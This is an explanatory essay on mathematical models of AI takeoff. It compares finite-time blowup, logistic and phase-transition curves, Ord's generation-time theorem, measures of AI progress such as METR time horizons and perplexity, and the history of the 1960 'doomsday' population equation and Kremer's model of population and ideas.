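# Finite-time blowup, logistic curves and phase transitions as models of AI takeoff

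## Three shapes of growth, and why they look alike early

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI systems go from roughly human-level ability at research to ability far beyond it, whether that takes weeks or decades. Most of the disagreement about takeoff concerns how long it will last and whether anything will stop it. Three kinds of model give different descriptions of it. In the first, AI progress feeds on itself so strongly that ability runs toward infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity or a finite-time blowup. In the second, growth slows and levels off along an S-shaped logistic curve. In the third, takeoff is a phase transition, like the freezing of water, in which progress changes character when some quantity crosses a threshold.

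Popular writing often uses the word "singularity" for all three. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of the term, including infinite progress in finite time, a shift to new forms of organisation, and the midpoint of a logistic curve. Someone who expects a singularity may therefore expect either growth without limit or growth that is about to slow down.

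### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The models all derive from an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Many quotations omit that condition.

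Good began with a machine that already outperforms people at everything, but the loop can start well before such a machine exists. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "recursive self-improvement" for any process in which AI helps to build its successors, even if people still do almost all the work or the gains soon fizzle out.

That last possibility matters because Good's reasoning implies a loop but not its speed. If each machine designs a successor 50 per cent more able than itself, and every design takes a year, ability grows by 50 per cent a year for as long as the loop runs. If the gains instead halve each time, from 50 per cent to 25 to 12.5 and so on, the machines keep improving for ever, but their ability never reaches 2.4 times its starting level. Good's premises are compatible with both cases, and also with a loop in which the designs arrive faster and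 faster.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

To turn the loop into an equation, let A be a measure of AI ability and dA/dt the speed at which A rises. The shape of the curve depends on how dA/dt varies with A.

Growth is exponential when A grows at a rate proportional to its current level, so dA/dt = kA, where k is a constant. A herd with steady birth and death rates grows this way, and so does a bank balance earning interest. The solution is A = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level, and A always takes the same time to double.

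Hyperbolic growth comes from increasing returns and follows dA/dt = kA^m, where the growth exponent m is greater than 1 (Ord, like many economists, writes this exponent as r). With m at 1.2, doubling A multiplies the speed of improvement by about 2.3, as would happen if an AI twice as able made research go somewhat more than twice as fast. Each doubling then takes less time than the last, and the doubling times shrink so steadily that infinitely many fit into a finite span of years. A passes every finite level before the end of that span, which is the date of the blowup. Some kinds of feedback outgrow every exponential but never blow up.

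Hardly anyone takes the hyperbola's infinity literally. Ord is not sure anybody in the field does, and Sandberg noted that few, if any, of the writers he surveyed found infinite progress plausible. Proponents of a hyperbola expect it to fit better than an exponential only for a while, until something the equation leaves out becomes dominant.

The logistic equation, dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), adds a ceiling K to exponential growth. While A is much smaller than K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. Once A passes half the ceiling, each year adds less than the year before. The slowdown comes from a limiting factor that strengthens as A grows, such as crowding in an animal population. For technology, Sandberg suggested that the universe may contain only so many useful facts, so that each discovery makes the next one harder to find. He was cautious about this because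 a limit on knowledge is much less obvious than a limit on land or fuel.

Hyperbolic growth can also hit a ceiling. Ord points out that if the ceiling is many orders of magnitude above the present level, hyperbolic growth might last only a short time and still cover an enormous range of ability. People who disagree about takeoff can therefore agree that a ceiling exists but disagree about how high it is and how growth behaves on the way there.

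### Phase transitions

In a phase transition, some quantity changes slowly and smoothly, and the behaviour of the whole system changes when that quantity crosses a critical value. For example, water gradually cooled from 20°C to 1°C remains liquid, but it turns to ice when cooled below 0°C.

An exponential, a hyperbola and a logistic curve each follow one rule from start to finish. In a phase transition, the rule changes at a threshold, and growth after that can take any shape. For example, AI ability might rise at a steady exponential rate while people do the essential parts of the research. Once AI could do all of those parts, progress might switch to a steeper exponential, a hyperbola, or a short burst that soon levels off. Researchers have proposed several thresholds for AI, not all of which resemble freezing.

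The threshold model and the blowup model can also describe the same event. Sandberg quotes Johansen and Sornette, who held that singularities never occur in nature but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". On that reading, a hyperbola that fits the data well is a sign that a new regime will begin before the blowup date, though the equation doesn't show what that regime will be like.

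### A worked example

The three example curves start at A = 1 and initially grow at a continuous rate of 40 per cent a year, which for the exponential compounds to about 49 per cent over the first full year. The exponential is A = e^(0.4t). The hyperbola, with m = 1.2, is A = (1 − 0.08t)^(−5), which blows up at 12.5 years, when 0.08t reaches 1. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic (m = 1.2) | Logistic (ceiling 100) |
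|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 12.9 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 55 | 3,125 | 36.5 |

After two years the hyperbola is about 7 per cent above the exponential, and the logistic curve is less than 1 per cent below it. By year 5 the hyperbola is 74 per cent above the exponential, but the logistic curve is only 4 per cent below it. By year 10 the three curves are easy to tell apart. The hyperbola's first doubling takes 1.62 years, its second 1.41 and its third 1.23. Each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 12.5 years.

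The ceiling is especially hard to estimate early on. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 changes the logistic value at year 5 only from 7.1 to 7.4, so an observer then would need measurements accurate to within a few per cent to notice a tenfold difference in where growth will end. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives this as a reason for not fitting logistic curves to its own data. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the left side of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

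The difficulty matters in practice because the curves give different amounts of *warning time*, the interval between a recognisable sign that takeoff is coming and the point at which it is too late to act. Suppose, for illustration, that people would recognise the sign when A reached 10 and could no longer change course once A reached 100. They would have 5.8 years on the exponential and 2.9 on the hyperbola. The logistic curve would approach 100 but never reach it. The shape of the curve also affects how well a *policy lever* works, meaning anything a government or company can change to alter the path. Ord's examples include caps on how much capability may rise in a month, enforced pauses at set levels of capability, and bans on certain ways of automating AI research. A monthly cap would restrict growth more and more on a hyperbola, but hardly at all on a logistic curve near its ceiling.

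### Measuring AI progress

A is an abstraction, and researchers need something they can count. Much of the recent evidence uses one of three measures.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI succeeds 50 per cent of the time. To estimate it, METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve to each AI's success rate against those times. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works, since AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Most of the tasks are self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear criteria for success, and METR found that AI agents do worse on messier work.

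The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines an AI's scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a statistical model that estimates the ability of every AI and the difficulty of every benchmark together on one scale, so that an AI should score 50 per cent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. But a change in the index's slope is meaningful, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, lists detecting sudden accelerations as one use of the index.

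*Pretraining loss* measures how well a model predicts text, which it learns to do in the first and largest stage of training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The pretraining loss is the average of this value over every word or word fragment in the test text. A probability of 50 per cent contributes 0.69 and one of 90 per cent contributes 0.11, so lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

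OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers adopt perplexity as a common measure for safety standards, and published OpenAI's own record. According to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that record covers 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of training. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the proposal in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, but objected that perplexity misses everything models gain from later training, and that developers' scores are hard to compare because they split text into fragments differently and train on different data.

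### Noise and units

Real measurements are much less precise than the worked example requires. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, whereas the hyperbola and the exponential in the example differ by a factor of less than two at year 5. The interval was wide mainly because the model could already do nearly everything in METR's test suite, which left few tasks hard enough to find its limit. METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026), but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities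 are improving rapidly* that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

A long series of readings is more reliable than any single one. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. Individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. An error that shifts all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change the shape of the curve, but an error that grows with task length can. For instance, if METR's most skilled testers worked on the hardest tasks, those tasks would appear too short, and a real acceleration would look weaker than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

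Even with better data, the shape of the growth curve would depend on the unit chosen. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Time horizon can therefore grow at a steady exponential rate while progress measured by difficulty is uneven. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon, so a straight line on the index and an exponential in time horizon could describe the same progress.

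Whether growth is exponential or hyperbolic therefore depends partly on what one measures. Blowups and ceilings usually remain when the measure changes. The logarithm of the hyperbola in the example climbs far more slowly but still goes to infinity at 12.5 years, and the logarithm of the logistic curve still has a ceiling. Measures with a built-in limit are the exception. A benchmark score cannot pass 100 per cent and pretraining loss cannot fall below zero, so both would eventually flatten even if the underlying ability were growing without limit.

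## When feedback can reach infinity in finite time

### Solving the growth equation

The equation dA/dt = kA^m has an exact solution for every value of m. Collecting the A terms on one side gives A^(−m) dA = k dt. Integrating from the starting level A₀ then gives, for any m other than 1:

A^(1−m) = A₀^(1−m) + (1 − m)kt

If m is below 1, A grows as a power of time. When m is 0, A grows in a straight line, and when m is ½, its growth approaches t². Even when m is 0.999 and growth approaches t^1000, A eventually falls below every growing exponential. If m is exactly 1, the integral is a logarithm and the solution is the exponential A₀e^(kt).

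If m is above 1, it helps to write A^(1−m) as 1/A^(m−1). This quantity falls at a constant rate, so it reaches zero on a definite date, and A goes to infinity as it does. The date is:

t* = 1 / [(m − 1)kA₀^(m−1)]

The time to blowup is 1 divided by the product of m − 1 and the initial growth rate, kA₀^(m−1). For the hyperbola in the worked example, that is 1/(0.2 × 0.4), or 12.5 years. With the same initial growth rate, the blowup would come at 25 years if m were 1.1 and at 250 years if m were 1.01. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked through this family of curves in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) and showed that the blowup comes later as m approaches 1 but its date stays finite for any m above 1.

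When m is near 1, a small error in m produces a large error in the date. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) illustrated this with a probability distribution for the strength of the feedback, matched to a published range of estimates, and an initial doubling time of roughly 4.5 months. The distribution gave a 74 per cent chance that m was above 1. In those cases, the median time to blowup was 17.3 months, but 15 per cent of them took more than five years. Their average time was infinite, because values of m barely above 1 put the blowup so far away.

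### Faster than exponential, without a blowup

A power of A is a convenient choice, but the speed of progress could depend on A in some other way. Ord therefore starts from the general equation dA/dt = f(A). Climbing a small distance dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from A₀ to infinity is the sum of all those small times:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

A blows up in finite time if this integral is finite and f(A) stays positive as A increases. For f(A) = kA^m, the integral is finite exactly when m is above 1. Within that family, any growth that outpaces every exponential also blows up, but this isn't true for every f.

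The equation dA/dt = A log A is a counterexample. Let B be the natural logarithm of A. Then dB/dt = (dA/dt)/A = log A = B, so B grows exponentially and A grows as the exponential of an exponential. For any starting value A₀ above 1, the solution is A = A₀^(e^t). Growing from 10 to 10^10 takes about 2.3 units of time, as does each further step to 10^100 and 10^1000. But A is finite at every time, because the time it takes to grow is given by the integral of 1/(A log A), which is log(log A), and this rises very slowly but has no upper limit.

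Multiplying by a further factor of log(log A) gives a triple exponential, which still doesn't blow up, and the same pattern continues with each further nested logarithm. Raising the last factor to any power above 1 makes A reach infinity in finite time. Moravec found the same boundary by experiment. He got a double exponential when he used 1 + log A as the extra factor, but when he squared that factor, A went to infinity at t = 1.

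Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, modelled the world's stock of knowledge, W, and the speed of computers, V. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed, so that V = e^W. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, computer speed then grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, both quantities reach infinity in finite time. Moravec thought V = e^W was far too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker assumptions. The model still blew up with V = W², which might hold if knowledge raised both the power of each computer and the number of computers. With V = W, growth was only exponential. Both results follow from the integral condition, since 1/W² has a finite integral out to infinity and 1/W does not.

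The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred A log A. According to Sandberg, Kurzweil reasoned that a network serves more people as it grows, but its value to each of them rises only with the logarithm of its size. Ord applies the same form to AI research, where A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of the total, perhaps because they learn a little from each other. He thinks this is possible but fragile, because duplicated work or ideas that get harder to find could easily push growth below the boundary.

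Kurzweil also doubted that a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. *The Singularity Is Near* describes growth rates that stay finite but look vertical to unenhanced humans. His model produced double-exponential growth by assuming that computing resources grow exponentially regardless of knowledge. Sandberg objected that if new knowledge also increased those resources, as seems likely, the model would reach infinity in finite time.

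### Feedback in discrete steps

All these equations assume that each improvement immediately contributes to further improvements. In practice, developers have to find the improvement, train a system that uses it and deploy that system. Ord compares this delay to that of a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps. Most purposes don't require modelling the steps, but they determine whether a blowup is possible.

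Let A_n be ability after n trips round the loop, and let each trip add f(A_n). If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the first five trips take it to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², ability reaches infinity at t = 1. In the stepwise version, A_n is finite for every n, whatever f is, because it is the starting value plus finitely many finite amounts.

For a blowup, infinitely many trips must therefore fit into a finite time. Ord calls the duration of a trip the *generation time*, a term that biologists use for populations and physicists for nuclear chain reactions. Writing T_n for the duration of the nth trip and ΔA_n for the gain it brings, his theorem is:

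A blows up in finite time if and only if ΣT_n is finite and ΣΔA_n = +∞

For A to reach infinity in finite time, the generation times must add up to a finite number and the gains must add up to infinity. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many trips are complete by any date, so A is still finite. If the gains have a finite sum, A stays below a fixed level however many trips there are. If both conditions hold, infinitely many trips finish before a fixed date, and A grows past every level.

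The gain from each trip around the feedback loop doesn't have to grow for the total to reach infinity. Adding 1 on each trip is enough, and so is adding 1/n on the nth trip, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has no upper limit. For the same reason, if the nth trip lasts 1/n, the total time is infinite, so the trips aren't shortening quickly enough. If the nth trip lasts 1/2^n, the total time is 1.

Ord uses a pair of extreme cases to show how sharp the boundary is. In the first, the nth trip lasts 1/n and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth trip lasts 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second blows up, but the first is far more explosive for any practical purpose, so whether a curve eventually blows up is a poor guide to how high it will be in the meantime. Starting from A = 1, the first passes 10^600 on its fourth trip, after about 2.1 units of time. The second has added only about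 14 to A after a million trips and 13.5 units of time, and it blows up at about 100.6 units.

The theorem also distinguishes generation time from doubling time. If every trip takes a year but the gains grow fast enough, A's doubling time shrinks toward zero without a blowup. Falling doubling times are a sign of super-exponential growth, but a blowup requires the trips to get shorter.

### Solomonoff's example, with and without a floor

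In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985) modeled a feedback loop that speeds itself up. He considered a community of computer scientists made up of people and machines of human ability. With people alone, the cost of computing halved every four years, and he assumed that doubling the community would halve that time. As computing got cheaper, the same budget would buy more artificial scientists, who would speed up the fall in cost. His equations blow up after 4.62 years if a year's budget could buy, at the starting price, as many artificial scientists as there are human ones. With a tenth of that budget the blowup takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51.

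Ord reduces this model to a sequence that can be worked out by hand. Computing speed first doubles in 2 years. The artificial researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 1 year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The generation times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years, and each generation doubles the speed, so both conditions of the theorem hold and the blowup comes at year 4. The tenth doubling finishes about a day and a half before the blowup.

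Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a chip factory cannot retool any faster. The first four doublings are unaffected, but every later one takes three months, so speed grows by a factor of 16 a year. If the minimum were one month, speed would eventually grow by a factor of 4,096 a year.

| Year | No floor | Three-month floor | One-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
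| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 | 64 |
| 5 | – | 512 | 262,144 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 | 1.07 billion |

Any floor on the time per trip, even one second, removes the blowup, because only finitely many trips then fit into any finite period. Growth here becomes exponential because each trip still doubles the speed. If the gain per trip kept rising, growth would remain super-exponential even with the floor.

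Li and colleagues reached a similar result without dividing progress into steps. In their model, AI systems contribute to research only after a fixed delay, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the latest level of ability. They proved that any delay prevents a blowup, however strong the feedback. With m at 1.39 and an initial doubling time of about 4.5 months, the equation without a delay blows up after 16.65 months. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. This double-exponential growth is still fast, although A remains finite at all times.

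### A path that joins the three models

Ord thinks a floor on generation time is likely, and he combines it with a ceiling on ability to describe a path with four phases:

1. People do the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more and more of the work. Generation times fall toward machine speed, so the growth rate climbs and the curve is super-exponential.
3. Generation times reach their floor. If each trip still multiplies ability by the same factor, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before.
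4. Ability nears its ceiling, and the curve bends over into the top of a logistic.

The second phase can look like a hyperbola. Suppose every trip raises ability by 50 per cent, the first trip takes 12 months, and each later trip takes 10 per cent less time than the last. With no floor on trip time, the trips add up to 120 months, so the blowup comes at year 10. Ability at the end of each trip lies exactly on a hyperbola with an m of about 1.26. If the floor is one month, the path leaves that hyperbola after the 24th trip, at about 9.2 years, when ability is nearly 17,000 times its starting level. Ability then grows by a factor of about 130 a year, compared with 50 per cent in the first year. At year 10, when the hyperbola reaches infinity, ability is about 650,000 times its starting level.

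An analyst who fitted a hyperbola in year 8 would get an excellent fit and a predicted blowup two years later. The data would not reveal the floor, so the analyst would have to learn about it from other evidence, such as how long it takes to complete a training run or build a chip factory.

The phases do not have to come in this order. If the ceiling is low, ability could level off while generation times are still falling, so there would be no machine-speed exponential. If each trip added a fixed amount of ability instead of a fixed percentage, growth in the third phase would be linear. Ord considers the constant percentage quite plausible, but his theorem doesn't require it.

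### When infinity is harmless

Some quantities can go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. Suppose a system fails on 10 per cent of its tasks, and its developers cut that rate by one percentage point every month. The average number of tasks per failure starts at 10 and rises to 20 after five months and 100 after nine. After ten months it is infinite, because the system has stopped failing. Steady progress toward a perfect score has produced a hyperbola with an m of 2.

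Engineers use a similar measure, the mean time between failures. Ord takes it as his main example of a coordinate singularity, the physicists' term for an infinity that comes only from the choice of measure. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that it came from his coordinates and that nothing physical becomes infinite there.

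METR's time horizon resembles a time between failures. If it went to infinity, an AI could do the kinds of task in METR's tests with perfect reliability at any length. It might still be poor at learning on the job or at original work, which those tests do not cover, and another AI might solve much harder problems with much less computation. Ord also doubts that a measure like this would drive generation times down, since it measures how long a system can keep going, not how fast it works. Computational efficiency has a related weakness, because even unlimited computation might not make today's kinds of AI good at work whose quality nobody can score automatically.

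The hyperbola in the worked example still blows up when A is replaced by its logarithm. More generally, two measures that can only grow without limit together will both blow up on the same date if either does. For instance, an AI's Elo rating in chess is essentially the logarithm of its odds of beating a fixed opponent, so the rating and the odds would go to infinity on the same date.

### What a limited range of data can establish

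Researchers can measure the feedback only at levels of ability that AI has already reached, but whether a blowup occurs depends on the feedback at every higher level. Suppose m is 1.2 until ability is a million times today's, and 0.9 after that. The early data would fit a hyperbola, but there would be no blowup. If the two values were swapped, the early data would show growth slower than exponential, but there would still be a blowup. Rising growth rates don't prove that a blowup is coming either. Ord gives the example of monthly growth of 10 per cent, then 20, then 30. If that pattern continued, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than any exponential but never blows up.

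*Elasticity* means the percentage change in the speed of progress caused by a 1 per cent rise in ability. In the standard equation it equals m, and the later evidence includes several attempts to estimate it. An elasticity above 1 is evidence for a blowup and one below 1 is evidence against it, but a forecast also requires an assumption about how the elasticity changes as ability rises. Ord would add evidence on whether the elasticity is rising or falling, and on how quickly and how far generation times can shrink. The research roadmap *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) similarly argues that, in experiments on self-improving systems, gains over a few generations do not establish sustained acceleration, which also depends on resources and on how long each generation takes.

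Better instruments would not fully remove the difficulty. In Ord's pair of extreme cases, a million trips take 14.4 units of time if the generation times follow 1/n and 13.5 if they follow 1/n^1.01. Only the second schedule allows a blowup, but an observer with noisy measurements could not tell the two apart.

### How low the floor could be

The disagreement is about how far generation times can fall, since nobody in this debate claims they can reach zero. The loops that improve AI run at very different speeds. According to Ord, developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades, and a better pretraining process takes months. An AI can redesign its own scaffold, the software that surrounds the model and gives it tools, in seconds. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model inside the scaffold stays the same. The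 slower loops would then set the pace.

*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, estimates that training a model from scratch takes about three months. That time can shrink, because when a training method becomes twice as efficient, developers can use the gain to train an equally able model in half the time. On the paper's median estimates, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Halving the training time as well takes a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes only about 20 per cent longer.

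The delay was larger in Forethought's simple simulations, which began with training runs still at their old length. A typical case took 16 months to reach infinity instead of 5 when the initial run was 100 days, and 10 months when it was 30 days. Retraining slowed the acceleration in every simulation but did not stop it.

These results weaken the case for a floor of several months but don't rule one out, because they depend on developers being able to keep shortening training by spreading it over more chips. Forethought accepts that retraining could slow progress much more if they can't. Infinity in the calculation is also only a stand-in for whatever limit comes first.

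Improvements that need no retraining, such as better prompts, better tools and cheaper ways of running a model, are a harder problem for the argument. They can take effect almost at once, and the proof by Li and colleagues does not cover systems with both instantaneous and delayed feedback. If such improvements could sustain strong feedback by themselves, the length of a training run would not limit growth. Ord replies that they would soon run out. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about AI engineering and does not follow from his theorem.

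The effect of a minimum time per trip around the feedback loop also depends on how long that minimum is. If every trip doubles ability and takes at least a day, ability could grow by a factor of more than 10^109 in a year, and it would reach any realistic ceiling long before the lack of infinite growth made a difference. If the minimum is three months and the gain per trip is the same, ability can grow by at most a factor of 16 a year.

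For a modeller who never expected a literal infinity, the error from ignoring the floor depends on how far up the curve the forecast goes. In the example with 50 per cent gains, ability passes a thousand times its starting level after 102 months, with or without the one-month floor. Getting from there to a billion times takes another 17 or 18 months on the hyperbola and about 36 with the floor, which is twice as long. The hyperbola is therefore good enough for a forecast that stops at a thousand times, but one that goes to a billion needs an estimate of the minimum generation time, which is one reason Ord wants AI companies to report theirs. He also warns against taking comfort from the absence of a blowup, since a constant tenfold speed-up would compress a decade of progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve.

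Sandberg argued that a growth model's plausibility depends more on how well it fits past and present growth than on what it does at the infinity. Some economists have wrongly rejected hyperbolic models because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg objected that this reasoning requires a simplified model to hold for ever. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain infinities, which physicists treat as marking where the theories stop applying. Solomonoff likewise expected his own equations to fail near the infinity, probably because computing would stop getting cheaper at the assumed rate, but he still thought the artificial research community would grow at least a hundredfold first.

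## What long-run population and output data show

The best-known published date for a blowup comes from *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in *Science* by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot. They fitted a hyperbola to nearly two thousand years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and world population that day was about 8.3 billion. But the equation tracked world population closely for more than thirty years after publication, and economists have since found similar curves in a million years of population estimates and in world output. These records are the main evidence that real growth can stay close to a hyperbola for centuries.

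### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster and colleagues accepted that fruit flies in milk bottles follow a logistic curve but doubted that people do. People communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population may be better at overcoming hazards and improving its living conditions. The paper therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, N:

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

This is the standard hyperbolic equation with m equal to 1 + 1/k, and its solution is N = K/(t* − t)^k, where t* is the blowup date. The authors found 24 independent estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the three constants by least squares:

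N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The formula differed from the estimates by about 7 per cent on average. Because k is so close to 1, m is about 2.01, and the population doubles in roughly half the time left before the blowup.

*Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who called the exact day a joke. The fitted date had a margin of five and a half years either way, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Von Foerster's paper also joked that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Run backwards, the formula puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, more than ten times the age of the universe, so it could not have held for all of the past.

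### The formula and the actual population

| Mid-year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.03 | 7% too low |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.3 | 4% too low |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.1 | 15% too high |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 60% too high |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 3.6 times too high |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.3 | 58 times too high |

Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives the latest population figure, a UN projection for 1 July 2026, and puts current growth at 0.83 per cent a year.

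For three decades the real population was slightly higher than the formula predicted. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), dates the formula's failure to about 1993, halfway between its publication and the predicted doomsday. Comparing the formula with UN figures gives a similar date, with the prediction overtaking the real population between mid-1993 and mid-1994.

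The growth rate fell below the formula's prediction before total population did. The population table in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) shows average annual growth of 2.0 per cent in the 1960s, 1.9 per cent in the 1970s and 1.8 per cent in the 1980s, whereas the formula required 1.6, 1.9 and 2.4 per cent. Growth had therefore stopped accelerating by the 1970s, but population was already so far above the formula's prediction that a comparison of totals alone would not have revealed this for about twenty years.

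The growth predicted by the formula would soon have become biologically impossible anyway. By 2002 the formula required growth of 4 per cent a year, about the rate of the Hutterites, a religious community in North America with some of the highest birth rates on record. By 2020 it required the population to double in 3.2 years, which is impossible for a species that takes well over a decade to reach adulthood. This is the kind of floor on generation time that Ord describes. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, similarly argues that population growth had to stop being hyperbolic once the time left until the blowup was comparable with a human lifespan.

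### Kremer's model of people and ideas

Von Foerster and his co-authors said little about how coalitions raise the growth rate. The economist Kremer derived nearly the same equation from two assumptions about technology.

His first assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. Output depends on technology, A, and on population, p, but land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the last. Output is then Ap^α, with α below 1, and income per person is Ap^(α−1). When income is above subsistence, the population grows until income falls back to that level. Population therefore settles where

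p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

and ȳ is subsistence income. Better technology leads to more people, who are no richer than before.

The second assumption is that more people produce more ideas. An invention costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, and each person has the same small chance of making one. Technology then grows at the rate gp, where g is research productivity per person. Since population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, its growth rate is:

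(1/p) dp/dt = gp/(1−α)

The growth rate is proportional to the population, so m is exactly 2, very close to the 2.01 of the doomsday fit.

Growth is still hyperbolic if ideas get harder to find as technology advances, because each improvement supports a larger population, so more people look for the next one. Kremer also considered a version of the model, suggested by the economist Charles Jones, in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. If land receives a third of output, the population's growth rate then rises with p^(2/3), which makes m about 1.67. Adding capital and cutting land's share to a tenth raises m to 1.9.

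Independent evidence supports the Malthusian half of the model. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) compared countries between the years 1 and 1500 and found that better technology and more productive land were associated with denser populations, but not with significantly higher incomes.

Kremer tested the other half with a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated Eurasia and Africa from the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If people everywhere had been equally inventive and population had no effect on technology, the separated regions should have progressed at similar rates. But by about 1500, Eurasia and Africa had the most advanced technology and about 5 people per square kilometre, against roughly 0.4 in the Americas and 0.03 in Australia. Tasmanians had fewer kinds of tools than mainland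 Australians, and the people of Flinders Island had died out.

The ranking fits the theory, but it comes from only five regions, and larger land masses also had more plants and animals to domesticate. It also doesn't measure m, because the regions would rank in the same order even if a larger population sped up invention only slightly.

### The demographic transition

In Kremer's simple model, higher output always leads to more people. The *demographic transition* ended that pattern. As a country develops, better food, sanitation and medicine reduce its death rate, and its birth rate falls some decades later. The population grows quickly in between and more slowly afterward. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) dates the change to about 1880. After that, people had fewer children as output rose.

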